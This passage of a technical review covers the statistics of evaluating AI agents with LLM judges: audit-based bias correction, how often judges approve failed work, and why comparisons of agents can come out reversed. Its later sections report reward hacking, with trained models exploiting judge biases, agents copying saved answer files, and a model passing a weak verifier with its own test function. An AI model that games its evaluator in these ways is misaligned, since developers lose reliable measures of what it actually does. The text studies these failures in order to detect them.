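3. For each reviewed trajectory, subtract the guess from the human label *y* (1 for success, 0 for failure) and divide the result by *π*. If *π* is 0.1, each reviewed trajectory stands in for ten.
4. Add these corrections to the guesses and divide by the number of trajectories, *n*.

With *R* equal to 1 for a reviewed trajectory and 0 for any other, the estimate is

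$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)\right]$$

Suppose the new agent from the example produces 1,000 trajectories, the developer uses the judge's verdicts as guesses, and people review one trajectory in ten. The judge passes 64.8% of the trajectories. On average, the 100 reviewed trajectories include 12.6 false approvals and 5.8 false rejections, so the judge's pass rate is 6.8 points too high. Subtracting those points gives the true rate of 58%.

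The formula doesn't divide by the Youden index, and the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is terrible. For every trajectory, *R*/*π* averages 1 over all the random samples the developer might have drawn. On average, the judge's guess is therefore added once and subtracted once, which leaves the human label. A poor judge does make the corrections larger and the estimate noisier.

Ameur and colleagues call this method by its statistical name, augmented inverse-probability weighting, and list its requirements. The human labels must be correct. Every trajectory must have a known, nonzero chance of review. Reviewing only the trajectories that the judge marked as failures therefore doesn't work, because reviewers would never see a false approval. The guess for a trajectory can't depend on that trajectory's own human label.

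Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches in 250 runs of a semi-synthetic benchmark with four agents. They gave the reused correction the exact error rates for the calibration data, so its remaining error came from applying those rates to other agents.

| | Reused correction | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 24.5 points | under 0.3 points |
| Average absolute error | 16.8 points | 2.1 to 2.3 points |
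| 95% intervals that contained the true rate | 1.6% | 93.9% to 95.0% |

The reused correction never recovered the full ranking in the 250 runs, while the audited estimates usually did. The ranges in the last column cover two ways of choosing trajectories: with equal probabilities, or favoring cases where the outcome is uncertain. The choice made little difference, and in a separate simulation, equal probabilities gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation.

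The benchmark confirms the algebra, but its data are partly simulated, and it can't show how often real judges make errors this large. Ameur and colleagues say that tests on real agents with live LLM judges are still needed.

Developers could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of trajectory. In the four-agent benchmark, this worked about as well as auditing when the rates were known exactly, but estimating them takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues sorted trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task family and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new agent's trajectories belonged to kinds with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's trajectories reduced it to about 2 points.

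### How many human labels a judge can save

An unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to show which of two similar agents is better. In the example, the true difference is 2 points. Without a judge, people would need to label about 4,600 trajectories per agent to get a 95% margin of error of 2 points, if the two agents work on separate tasks. With this judge and an unlimited supply of judged trajectories, they would still need to label about 2,600 per agent.

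The number of labels a judge can save depends on the correlation *ρ* between its verdicts and the true outcomes. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make *n* randomly chosen labels worth more than *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) labels. They also prove that *ρ*² is at most one half when the judge's rate of agreement with the true labels is no higher than the success rate of the model it grades. In that case, *n* labels are worth at most 2*n*, so the judge can save at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it produces.

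In the experiments, the multiplier for pass/fail verdicts stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, even for some judges stronger than the model they graded. The limit doesn't apply when checking a task is much easier than doing it, which may be true of some agent work.

These limits apply even when a judge has high agreement with human labels. A judge that agrees with the true labels 95% of the time can overstate one agent's success rate by 5 points and understate another's by 5. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, agreement must exceed 99% for every model before raw verdicts can reliably rank models that differ by 2 points.

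The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the labels to measure the judge's error rates, can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge and scoring the agent from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues find that if the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the correction gives a more precise estimate only when the Youden index is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

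### Why repeated looks need a different interval

Because labels are expensive, a developer will want to check the results as they arrive and stop once one agent is clearly ahead. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this because, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, their guarantee holds only for a number of labels chosen in advance. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one check, and each further check is another chance to miss. A developer who stops at the first interval that shows one agent ahead will often stop on one of those misses.

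A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true success rate, however often anyone checks the results. The method assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible success rate. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets against that rate as results come in, at odds that would be fair if the rate were correct. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the interval leaves out every rate whose gambler has $20 or more.

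Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, checking the results after every trajectory up to 3,000. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence. The confidence sequence is wider, however, so the ordinary interval is better for a developer who will check the results only once.

The guarantee also requires the success rate to stay the same throughout the audit. If the developer changes the agent partway through, the labels from before and after the change describe two different agents, and the audit has to start again. The tasks must also be independent, and they may not be if many come from one software project. In a simulation of eight equally good agents, Ameur and colleagues found that ignoring this kind of grouping produced a false ranking 18.8% of the time. Treating each project as a unit reduced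 that to 3.5%.

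## Studies that check judges against verified outcomes

The formulas for shrinkage and reversal show how a judge's errors could affect a release decision. How often they do depends on the errors that real judges make, which researchers can measure only on tasks whose outcomes they can establish without the judge.

### Coding agents and executed tests

Li studied 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source software projects. The projects' own tests decide whether a fix works. All 35 submissions used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a language model work through a command line, so they differed mainly in the model and its settings. Their success rates ranged from 20% to 78% on the 250 problems Li used. Before collecting any judge verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive model versions to compare, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

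The judges read the problem and the agent's patch (its proposed code change), but not the tests. Three of them returned almost all of their verdicts. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

| Judge | Median false-approval rate (range across agents) | Median false-rejection rate | Average error in a version comparison | The same with reused error rates |
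|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% (8–95%) | 10% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% (10–90%) | 13% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% (2–69%) | 22% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

For a typical agent, two of the judges approved about two thirds of the patches that failed the tests. GPT-6 Sol was the best at telling good patches from bad ones, yet it made the largest errors when comparing versions. The accuracy of a comparison depends more on whether the judge's error rates are the same for both versions than on how low they are.

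The tests showed a clear improvement in nine of the 20 pairs, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference lay above zero. They showed no clear difference in the other 11. Three judges assessed each of those 11 pairs, and in eight of the 33 judgments the judge found an upgrade. For example, all three judges reported a gain of 10 to 16 points from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +8.9. In another pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a newer version of mini-SWE-agent and a higher effort setting. Its test-based success rate fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini reported a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol a gain of 9.6.

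The eight upgrades may still have been real. In six of them the tests' best estimate was also a gain, and 250 problems are too few to confirm a gain of a few points. In three of 27 cases, the judges also missed an improvement that the tests had established, but they never reported a clear decline where the tests showed a clear improvement. Their rankings of all 35 agents broadly matched the tests.

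Li also simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent. The simulated judges disagreed with the decisions based on the tests in about 33% of comparisons, compared with 18% for the real judges. The real judges probably agreed more often because the agent-dependent part of their errors favored the newer version, by 6.8 points on average, and the newer version usually was better. This bias more than offset the shrinkage, so the real judges overstated the average gain by 2.8 points. In this sample, the main danger was overconfidence in an upgrade rather than the release of a clearly worse agent.

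Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made the score less accurate in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The judges' median Youden indices were only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied any change in error rates by a factor of roughly 3 to 5. In 35% of cases it produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li changed to 0% or 100%. Some of the added error comes from sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies. But for the simulated judges, whose error rates were constant, the correction raised the error by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

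Reusing a judge's error rates raises the average error more for some judges than for others. The increase for Claude Opus 5.5 was only from 3.5 points to 5.2, measured on the part of the data it completed.

### Stronger agents' failures pass more often

In the worked example of a reversal, the new agent looked better because its failures were more convincing. Li found a similar pattern in the coding data. To allow for differences between tasks, Li compared a judge's approval rate for one agent's failed patches with its rate for other agents' failed patches on the same problem. By this measure, false approvals were 21 to 26 points more common for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also approved more of the stronger agents' working patches, but that increase was smaller, so the judges were worse at telling working patches from failed ones when the agents were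 stronger.

After submitting the paper, Li repeated the analysis with eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, and found a gap of 18 to 28 points between the stronger four and the weaker four. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this measure of false approvals averaged 0.94, compared with 0.82 in the first group. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to mini-SWE-agent, but both groups worked on the same 250 problems, so it may not hold for other tasks.

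The evidence from agents that use websites is weaker. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) published web-agent trajectories with expert labels and the verdicts of automatic evaluators. When Li reanalyzed them, all 15 evaluators approved the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 points on average. They approved the weakest agent's failures less often, by 7 points. With only four agents, this pattern could be due to chance.

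Nobody has established why judges approve stronger agents' failures more often. One plausible explanation is that better models describe their work more persuasively. Li tested this with 21 agents and 100 problems by showing judges each patch alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. Adding the agent's own message to the patch changed the false-approval rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero, and the intervals rule out average increases above about 3.5 points. The experiment doesn't cover judges that read the whole trajectory, where an agent has many more chances to describe its work favorably.

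Another possible explanation, that failures look convincing when they come close to a solution, fits the web data but not the coding data. If it were right, judges should approve more failures on tasks that other agents solved. In the web data, false approvals rose from 12% on tasks that no other agent solved to between 23% and 26% on the rest. In the coding data, however, false approvals were 38 to 48 percentage points less common on problems that every other agent solved than on problems that none did. Task difficulty therefore doesn't consistently predict whether a judge will accept a failed attempt.

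Judges can also fail to recognize successes, and they seem to do so more often on long trajectories. Ameur and colleagues cite, but didn't rerun, an analysis of the same web data in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues point out that the analysis doesn't show that length causes the drop. Long trajectories may come from harder or less familiar tasks.

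### Close pairs and a reversed result

*GAUGE*, by researchers at Amazon, measured how well judges choose between agents of similar quality. It tested 25 configurations of 14 models on retail and airline customer service, with a language model playing the customer. A judge scored each conversation, and mostly automatic checks of the final database state determined whether the agent had done what the customer asked.

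The judge's ranking of all 25 configurations was close to the verified ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' verified success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%), compared with about 50% expected by chance. For pairs further apart, it did so in 0.9%. The overall correlation is high because most pairs are far apart and easy to rank, but among the better half of the agents, 55% of pairs were within 10 points.

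The 31% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 50%. Each agent had only about 150 conversations, so the verified success rates are noisy too, and some of the "worse" agents may not have been worse. One remedy that did help was to leave a pair undecided when the judge's scores for the two agents differed by no more than their sampling noise. The error rate on the remaining close pairs fell to 14.8%, but the developer then needs another way to decide the pairs left undecided.

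*GAUGE* also shows that a judge can match human ratings closely without measuring task success. Three people rated how satisfied the customer would be in 150 conversations, and two judges reproduced those ratings well. But 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfying had failed the customer's task, about the same as in the whole sample (57.3%). Among the conversations with deliberately weakened agents, the one with the highest average rating broke off in the middle of the task.

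A judge instructed instead to put policy compliance and task resolution first did better. It was given the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations.

Even a judge that looks for the right kind of evidence can apply a stricter standard than the reference. Li found an example in customer-service conversations from τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark used in *GAUGE*. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each attempted 155 tasks four times. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the database checks. Three judges also scored GPT-4o lower, but by too wide a margin. GPT-6 Sol scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1, so a developer who relied on that judge would have confidently released the worse agent.

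The reversal seems to come from a single policy rule that agents must not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database checks don't test for it, but the judge was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's roughly 390 successful conversations and cited the rule in 32% of those rejections. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's roughly 350 successes and never cited the rule.

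If the judge had passed the conversations where it cited the rule, it would have rejected about 61% of Claude's successes instead of 90%, compared with 68% of GPT-4o's. The rule could therefore explain the whole difference in how often the judge recognized the two agents' successes. The judge was arguably right about the policy and wrong only about whether the database ended in the correct state. The developer has to decide whether policy compliance or the final database state matters before calling the judge's verdicts errors.

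### Mistakes on web, phone and tool tasks

Other benchmarks are less relevant to release decisions but give more detail on the kinds of mistakes judges make. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 trajectories from four web agents and tested 12 judges on them. Between 30% and 48% of the trajectories that a judge approved were failures. The false-approval rate, which is the share of all failures that a judge approved, was lower because the agents succeeded on only 17% to 33% of tasks. In Li's reanalysis, one GPT-4o judge approved between 5% and 18% of failures, depending on the agent.

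The benchmarks' official rule-based checks made the opposite mistake, rejecting 44% of the successful trajectories. Only 16% of the trajectories they passed were failures. The best judges recognized far more of the successes but also passed more failures. The study's judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer models may do better on the same trajectories.

For agents that operate smartphones, the direction of the errors depends on the underlying model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, combined six judging methods with five models and tested all 30 combinations on 931 trajectories that people had labeled. The judges misjudged between 9% and 24% of them. To find mistakes that didn't depend on the method, Wang and colleagues looked for trajectories that at least four of five methods got wrong:

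| Model behind the judges | False approvals | False rejections | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 18 | 30 | Relying on the last screenshot and missing earlier evidence of success |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71 | 7 | Missing a condition in the task, such as "nearest"; accepting partly finished work |

A simple method, which gave the model up to 48 screenshots sampled evenly from the trajectory, matched or outperformed the elaborate ones in most comparisons. With GPT-5-mini, it used about a sixth as many tokens as the elaborate method that used the most.

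The judges' errors changed benchmark rankings. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, and the choice of judge moved some of them by up to 13 places. More accurate judges gave more faithful rankings, with a correlation of 0.89. But the share of a judge's passes that were correct was unrelated to the quality of its ranking, because a judge can have a high share by passing only the most obvious successes. The errors also affected training when the verdicts served as rewards. The same agent reached a 54.6% success rate on a set of easy tasks after training with a rule-based checker that was 94.6% accurate, and between 39.9% and 45.4% with three less accurate model judges.

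*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower task, in which an agent plans a series of tool calls for a business request. Code scored each plan's choice of tools, inputs, order and completeness against a known correct plan. Six judges scored the same four things, and the study reports how closely their scores matched the code's, where 100% is a perfect match.

When the request was vague and the judge didn't see the correct plan, the choice of judge hardly mattered. Although the six judges ranged from small open models to leading commercial ones, their results for any one agent were within about 4 points of each other. Verma and colleagues describe a ceiling of 77% to 82%, but the results ranged from 69% for the weakest agent to 85% for the strongest. The judges' results were similar partly because the instructions told them to give full marks by default. All the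 judges then gave generous scores, which matched the code best for agents that made few mistakes. Changing the default improved the results by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest agents and by at most 1 point for the others.

Showing judges the correct plan made two of the strongest ones worse on average, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. On hard requests, Gemini scored 84.6% with no plan and 78.9% with the correct plan. It also scored 78.9% when Verma and colleagues showed it a plan from an unrelated request. In that test, having a plan to compare against seems to have affected the judge more than what the plan contained.

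Judges sometimes give credit for work the agent didn't do. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 233 tasks, for 9,218 runs. Automatic rules flagged suspicious scores, such as points for an empty output or a missing file, and a second model from a different family checked them against the record of the agent's actions. The second model found 143 positive scores that the record didn't support. In 86 of these cases the agent had been stuck in a loop, and in 20 the judge had mistaken text that looked like a tool call for a real one. The 12 models that the researchers ran on their own hardware accounted for 124 of the 143.

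These 143 scores are 1.6% of all runs. That figure isn't a false-approval rate, because Liu and colleagues audited only the flagged scores, so the points for a convincing failure that broke none of the rules would have stood.

### Whether more judges help

Adding judges is a natural response to these errors, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If *k* judges are equally accurate on average and each pair's errors have a correlation of *c*, averaging their scores reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

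$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}$$

The value can never exceed 1/*c*, however many judges the developer adds.

To measure *c*, researchers have to separate shared errors from shared correct answers, since two perfect judges would also always agree. They can compare verdicts on trajectories with the same true outcome, where any remaining correlation comes from errors. In the analysis of web trajectories that Ameur and colleagues cite, the dependence between judges was 0.41 to 0.70 with outcome and trajectory length held fixed. If these figures are treated as ordinary correlations, six such judges are equivalent to between 1.3 and 2.0 independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.4. Two of the judges used the same underlying model, which may account for the high end of the range.

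In the phone-agent data, too, the judges approved many of the same failures, even though GPT-5-mini and Qwen seem to have opposite weaknesses. Of the 18 failures that nearly all the GPT-5-mini methods approved, nearly all the Qwen methods also approved 17. If the two sets were independent, we would expect an overlap of about three. Requiring both models to approve would therefore have caught very few of the hardest false approvals. Wang and colleagues suggest that these cases are ambiguous. If so, some of the labels may be debatable too.

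Most of the measured gains from combining judges are small:

- In *GAUGE*, averaging four judges didn't help with close pairs because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong.
- On vague tool requests, Verma and colleagues found that a panel of six judges matched the code's scores 79.5% of the time on their measure, compared with 79.8% for the best single judge.
- On the coding problems, a majority vote of Li's three judges had an average comparison error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 points for a single judge. Averaging the probabilities they reported reduced it to 3.0.

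The customer-service conversations were an exception, because GPT-6 Sol's bias ran in the opposite direction from the other three judges'. When Li required three of the four judges to approve, the comparison error fell to 0.5 points on retail tasks and 2.7 on airline tasks. When Li required only two approvals, the estimated retail gap was 8.3 points too large. A developer without verified outcomes couldn't have known which rule to choose.

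Voting is more useful for trading one kind of error for the other than for improving accuracy. Wang and colleagues counted the votes of all six judging methods, with GPT-5-mini as the underlying model. Requiring three votes to approve gave a false-approval rate of about 12%, a false-rejection rate of 7%, and an overall accuracy of about 91%, the same as the best single method. Requiring five votes cut false approvals to 4% but raised false rejections to 33%, which may be a good trade when a false approval would do serious harm.

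### How much labeling a judge saves

Random audits are a more reliable remedy, but they need verified outcomes. To compare two versions, the developer can draw tasks at random and verify the outcomes of both versions on each. Li simulated such audits to see how much the judge's verdicts on the unaudited tasks narrow the interval for the difference between the versions.

| Work | Labeled tasks | Interval width from labels alone | Width with the judge's help | Saving |
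|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 14.9 points | 14.2 points | 5% |
| Web | 80 | 15.8 points | 13.8 points | 13% |
| Retail customer service | 40 | 17.3 points | 16.7 points | 3% |

The savings are small because two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Those tasks add nothing to the difference, so the judge helps only if it correctly identifies which version did better on the others. On the coding problems, the correlation between the judged and true differences on a task was 0.21, which makes 80 labels as informative as about 84 by the formula *n*/(1 − *ρ*²). Across all the comparisons, Li found an average gain of 8%, or about 87 labels.

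The figures in the table use PPI++. An older form of the method, which always gives the judge full weight, widened the coding interval to 19.8 points, so using the judge was worse than ignoring it. Labeling more of the tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed didn't help either.

The audits were still much more reliable than the judge alone. On the coding problems, about 94% of the audited intervals contained the true difference, close to the intended 95%. Intervals based on the judge's verdicts alone contained it in 80% of coding comparisons and 50% of retail ones. With 20 labeled tasks, only about 90% of the audited intervals contained it. Li suggests 40 labeled tasks as a rough minimum.

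An audit of 40 or 80 tasks still can't settle a close comparison. Suppose two versions differ by 5 points and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. Without a judge, a developer needs about 778 labeled tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference on future tasks. A judge as informative as the typical one on the web data would reduce that to 613, and one like the coding judges to about 740. Many benchmarks don't contain that many tasks, so the developer may have to accept an inconclusive result. Li recommends using judges to decide which comparisons deserve an audit and basing the release decision on the audit.

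When tests are easy to run, as they often are for code, the developer can skip the judge and test everything. The effort saved by using a judge matters most when a person has to determine each outcome.

### Imperfect labels and missing harm

The reference labels in these studies contain errors too. When two experts labeled the same web trajectories, they agreed on 89% of them. Verma and colleagues had a person check the code's scores for 120 of their records. The person agreed with 93% of the scores overall but only 83% of those for tool inputs, where the code penalized extra inputs that the person considered acceptable.

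For the coding study, Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of patches, giving it the developers' fix and the tests but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Its verdicts contradicted the test results for 23% of the failing patches that most judges had approved, 49% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected, and only 3% of the patches on which the tests and all the judges agreed. Some of the "false approvals" may therefore be working patches that failed an overly specific test.

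The disputed labels probably don't explain the main results. When Li adjusted for them, average false-approval rates fell by only 2 to 4 points, and stronger agents' failures still passed more often. But GPT-5.5 may share the judges' blind spots. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, and neither has labeled any yet.

The coding study has other limits. The judges saw only the problem and the patch, so a judge that can run the code might make far fewer errors. The versions were public releases, which may differ more than the versions a company compares internally. Li's code and the judges' individual verdicts are private, which makes the analysis hard for others to reproduce. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, also helped design the study and analyze its data.

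None of these benchmarks measures harm to a real user. A patch that fails a test usually just doesn't work, and the phone agents ran on emulated devices where no action could affect a real service. A judge that approves 40% of failed patches might approve a much larger or smaller share of attempts to delete a database. The false-approval rates here therefore can't replace *m*, the permission checker's false-approval rate, in the harm calculations.

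Of these studies, the one by Lù and colleagues comes closest to measuring harm. For each web trajectory, they asked whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, such as buying products nobody requested. They tested a GPT-4o mini judge on this question with four combinations of inputs. Experts found such side effects in only about 7% of the trajectories the judge flagged, and the judge missed between 24% and 68% of the trajectories that had them. When the same judge reported that an agent had completed its task, it was right in 61% to 65% of cases.

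## Experiments that train or select agents on a judge's verdicts

Checks against verified outcomes measure a judge's error rates on existing work. Those rates can change when a developer uses the judge to select or train agents, because both processes favor whatever the judge approves, including work it approves by mistake.

### Selecting from many candidates

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 candidate solutions, of which 50 are good, and keeps those that a judge passes. If the judge passes 90% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones, it passes on average 45 good ones and 47.5 bad ones. Only about 49% of the candidates the developer keeps are good, because the judge started with far more bad candidates than good ones.

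Selection still helps here, since 49% of the attempts that pass are good, compared with 5% of all attempts. But the judge's figures exaggerate the improvement. If an agent makes one attempt at each task, the judge passes 9% of its attempts and 5% are good. If it makes 16 independent attempts at each task and submits one that passes, it has something to submit on 79% of tasks, but a good submission on only 38%. The gap between judged and true success grows from 4 points to about 40, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed.

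Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found an even larger gap between judged and actual success, and almost no actual improvement. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote and judged 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and hidden tests determined which programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points too high. When the judge picked from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A model's attempts at the same problem probably often succeed or fail together, so choosing among them would help little.

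### How training spreads false approvals

Training on a judge's verdicts also changes what the agent produces. Suppose an agent learns to imitate the candidates that the judge passed in the first example, so its success rate rises from 5% to 49%. If the judge's errors were random, it will still reject 95% of the agent's bad candidates, and a second round of training will raise the success rate to 94%. But if the bad candidates passed because they share a feature that the judge mistakes for quality, all of the agent's bad candidates now have that feature. The false-approval rate then rises from 5% to about 100%, and further training won't raise the success rate.

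The classic measurements come from reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one reward model in place of human raters and trained others on its preferences. As they optimized responses against one of the trained models, the scores from the original model rose and then fell. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports a similar decline in methods that train no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add that the amount of optimization the preference data can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

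With LLM judges, the initial improvement may never come. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school math problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. At the start, every judge accepted 80% of correct answers. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which began with an accuracy of 61%:

| Source of the reward | False-approval rate at the start | After 100–150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps |
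|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | 99% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| Correct answers, no judge | | | 65% |

Training with the strongest judge did not visibly reduce accuracy, but that judge's false-approval rate still more than doubled. One answer it accepted was right until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. An even smaller model showed no clear gain from rewards for correct answers either, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judges.

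Zhou found the same pattern when Qwen3-4B judged its own math answers. Training raised its pass rate from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, and the false-approval rate rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou trained the model against a panel of three judges from different companies, all of which had to approve an answer, the panel's false-approval rate still rose from 41% to 73%. Having the judge write down its own answer before comparing cut false approvals to about 1%. This remedy needs a judge that can do the task, and the judge here could solve 93% of the problems. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 84% and the judge overstated it by only 9 points, because there were few wrong answers to approve.

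A judge that rarely approves wrong answers at the start of training can still do harm later. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker used to train models on arithmetic problems. Random errors only slowed training. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word and stopped improving early. When it passed any answer containing "python", they learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer false approvals at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage.

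The damage also extends to open-ended work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge score responses against written criteria and added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. The bonus for self-praise did the most harm:

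| Test | Before training | Trained without the bonus | Trained with the self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Health questions | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

Exploitation began earlier when the irrelevant feature already tended to appear in good responses. In the two settings without exploitation, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover.

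### A system that rewrites its own instructions

The same thing can happen when a system changes an agent's instructions but not its weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such a system, mostly on contract review. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, another drafts a small change to the agent's instructions, and a third, the "Teacher", reviews the draft. A coordinating agent then applies the change, reruns the test cases and keeps the change if the pass rate hasn't fallen. A related loop rewrote the instructions of a judge that scored code quality.

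Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure, and several of them began outside the judge:

- The system filled an agent's explanations with terms the judge favored. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.
- Agents found saved result files and copied the expected answers. On one set of 47 contract cases they scored 100%, compared with 68% when they had no access to files.
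- A data error labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system deleted the agent's correct tax rules to match the label.
- One change replaced a judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder. Software couldn't read the resulting output and recorded 3 out of 5 for everything, which was closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been.

Wahi also tried to make the code-quality judge less lenient by rewriting its instructions. At first, its scores exactly matched the reference labels for 46.3% of 54 code repositories. Over four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps, the figure stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Asking for the reasons before the score then raised it to 51.9%, which is 9.3 points above the previous round but only 5.6 points, or three repositories, above the starting point. Each figure comes from a single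 run, and a model produced 39 of the 54 reference labels. Changing the output order seems worthwhile, but the experiment is too small to show that better instructions can't work.

Wahi argues for using judges only for advice and basing decisions on fixed rules. In Wahi's recommended design, ordinary code rejects any change that is too long, breaks the output format or tells the agent to read files, and the Teacher can't overrule it. Some test cases stay hidden from the models that write the changes. Developers also include a case that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. A case that was impossible by accident had exposed the copied answers.

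Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. The Teacher had approved six of them, but they lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, which is good evidence for rerunning the tests after every change. The count may be too high, though, because it includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi elsewhere says was caught only by a human audit.

The paper argues that the safeguards help overall but doesn't test this by comparing the system with and without them. In the largest test of hidden cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. Hidden cases also can't expose a judge's bias if the same judge scores them, because terms the judge favors could raise both pass rates.

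### Choosing which successes to audit

Detecting false approvals takes evidence from outside the training loop. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the data available during training generally isn't enough to identify which approvals are wrong. Reliable checks are often too expensive to run on every attempt, so the developer has to choose which attempts to check.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to choose which passes to audit. Its verifiers are ordinary programs rather than LLM judges, but the problem is the same. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each programming problem. The weak verifier ran the problem's tests unless a solution supplied its own test function, which it ran instead, so the model could pass without solving the problem. The strong verifier always ran the real tests. Training started from a model that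 cheated successfully in about 24% of attempts and continued for 40 steps, with enough audits to check about a third of the passes.

| Passes checked by the strong verifier | False successes, as a share of attempts in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual passes chosen at random | 46–56% |
| All passes on randomly chosen problems | 36–52% |
| All passes on the problems with the fewest passes | Near zero |

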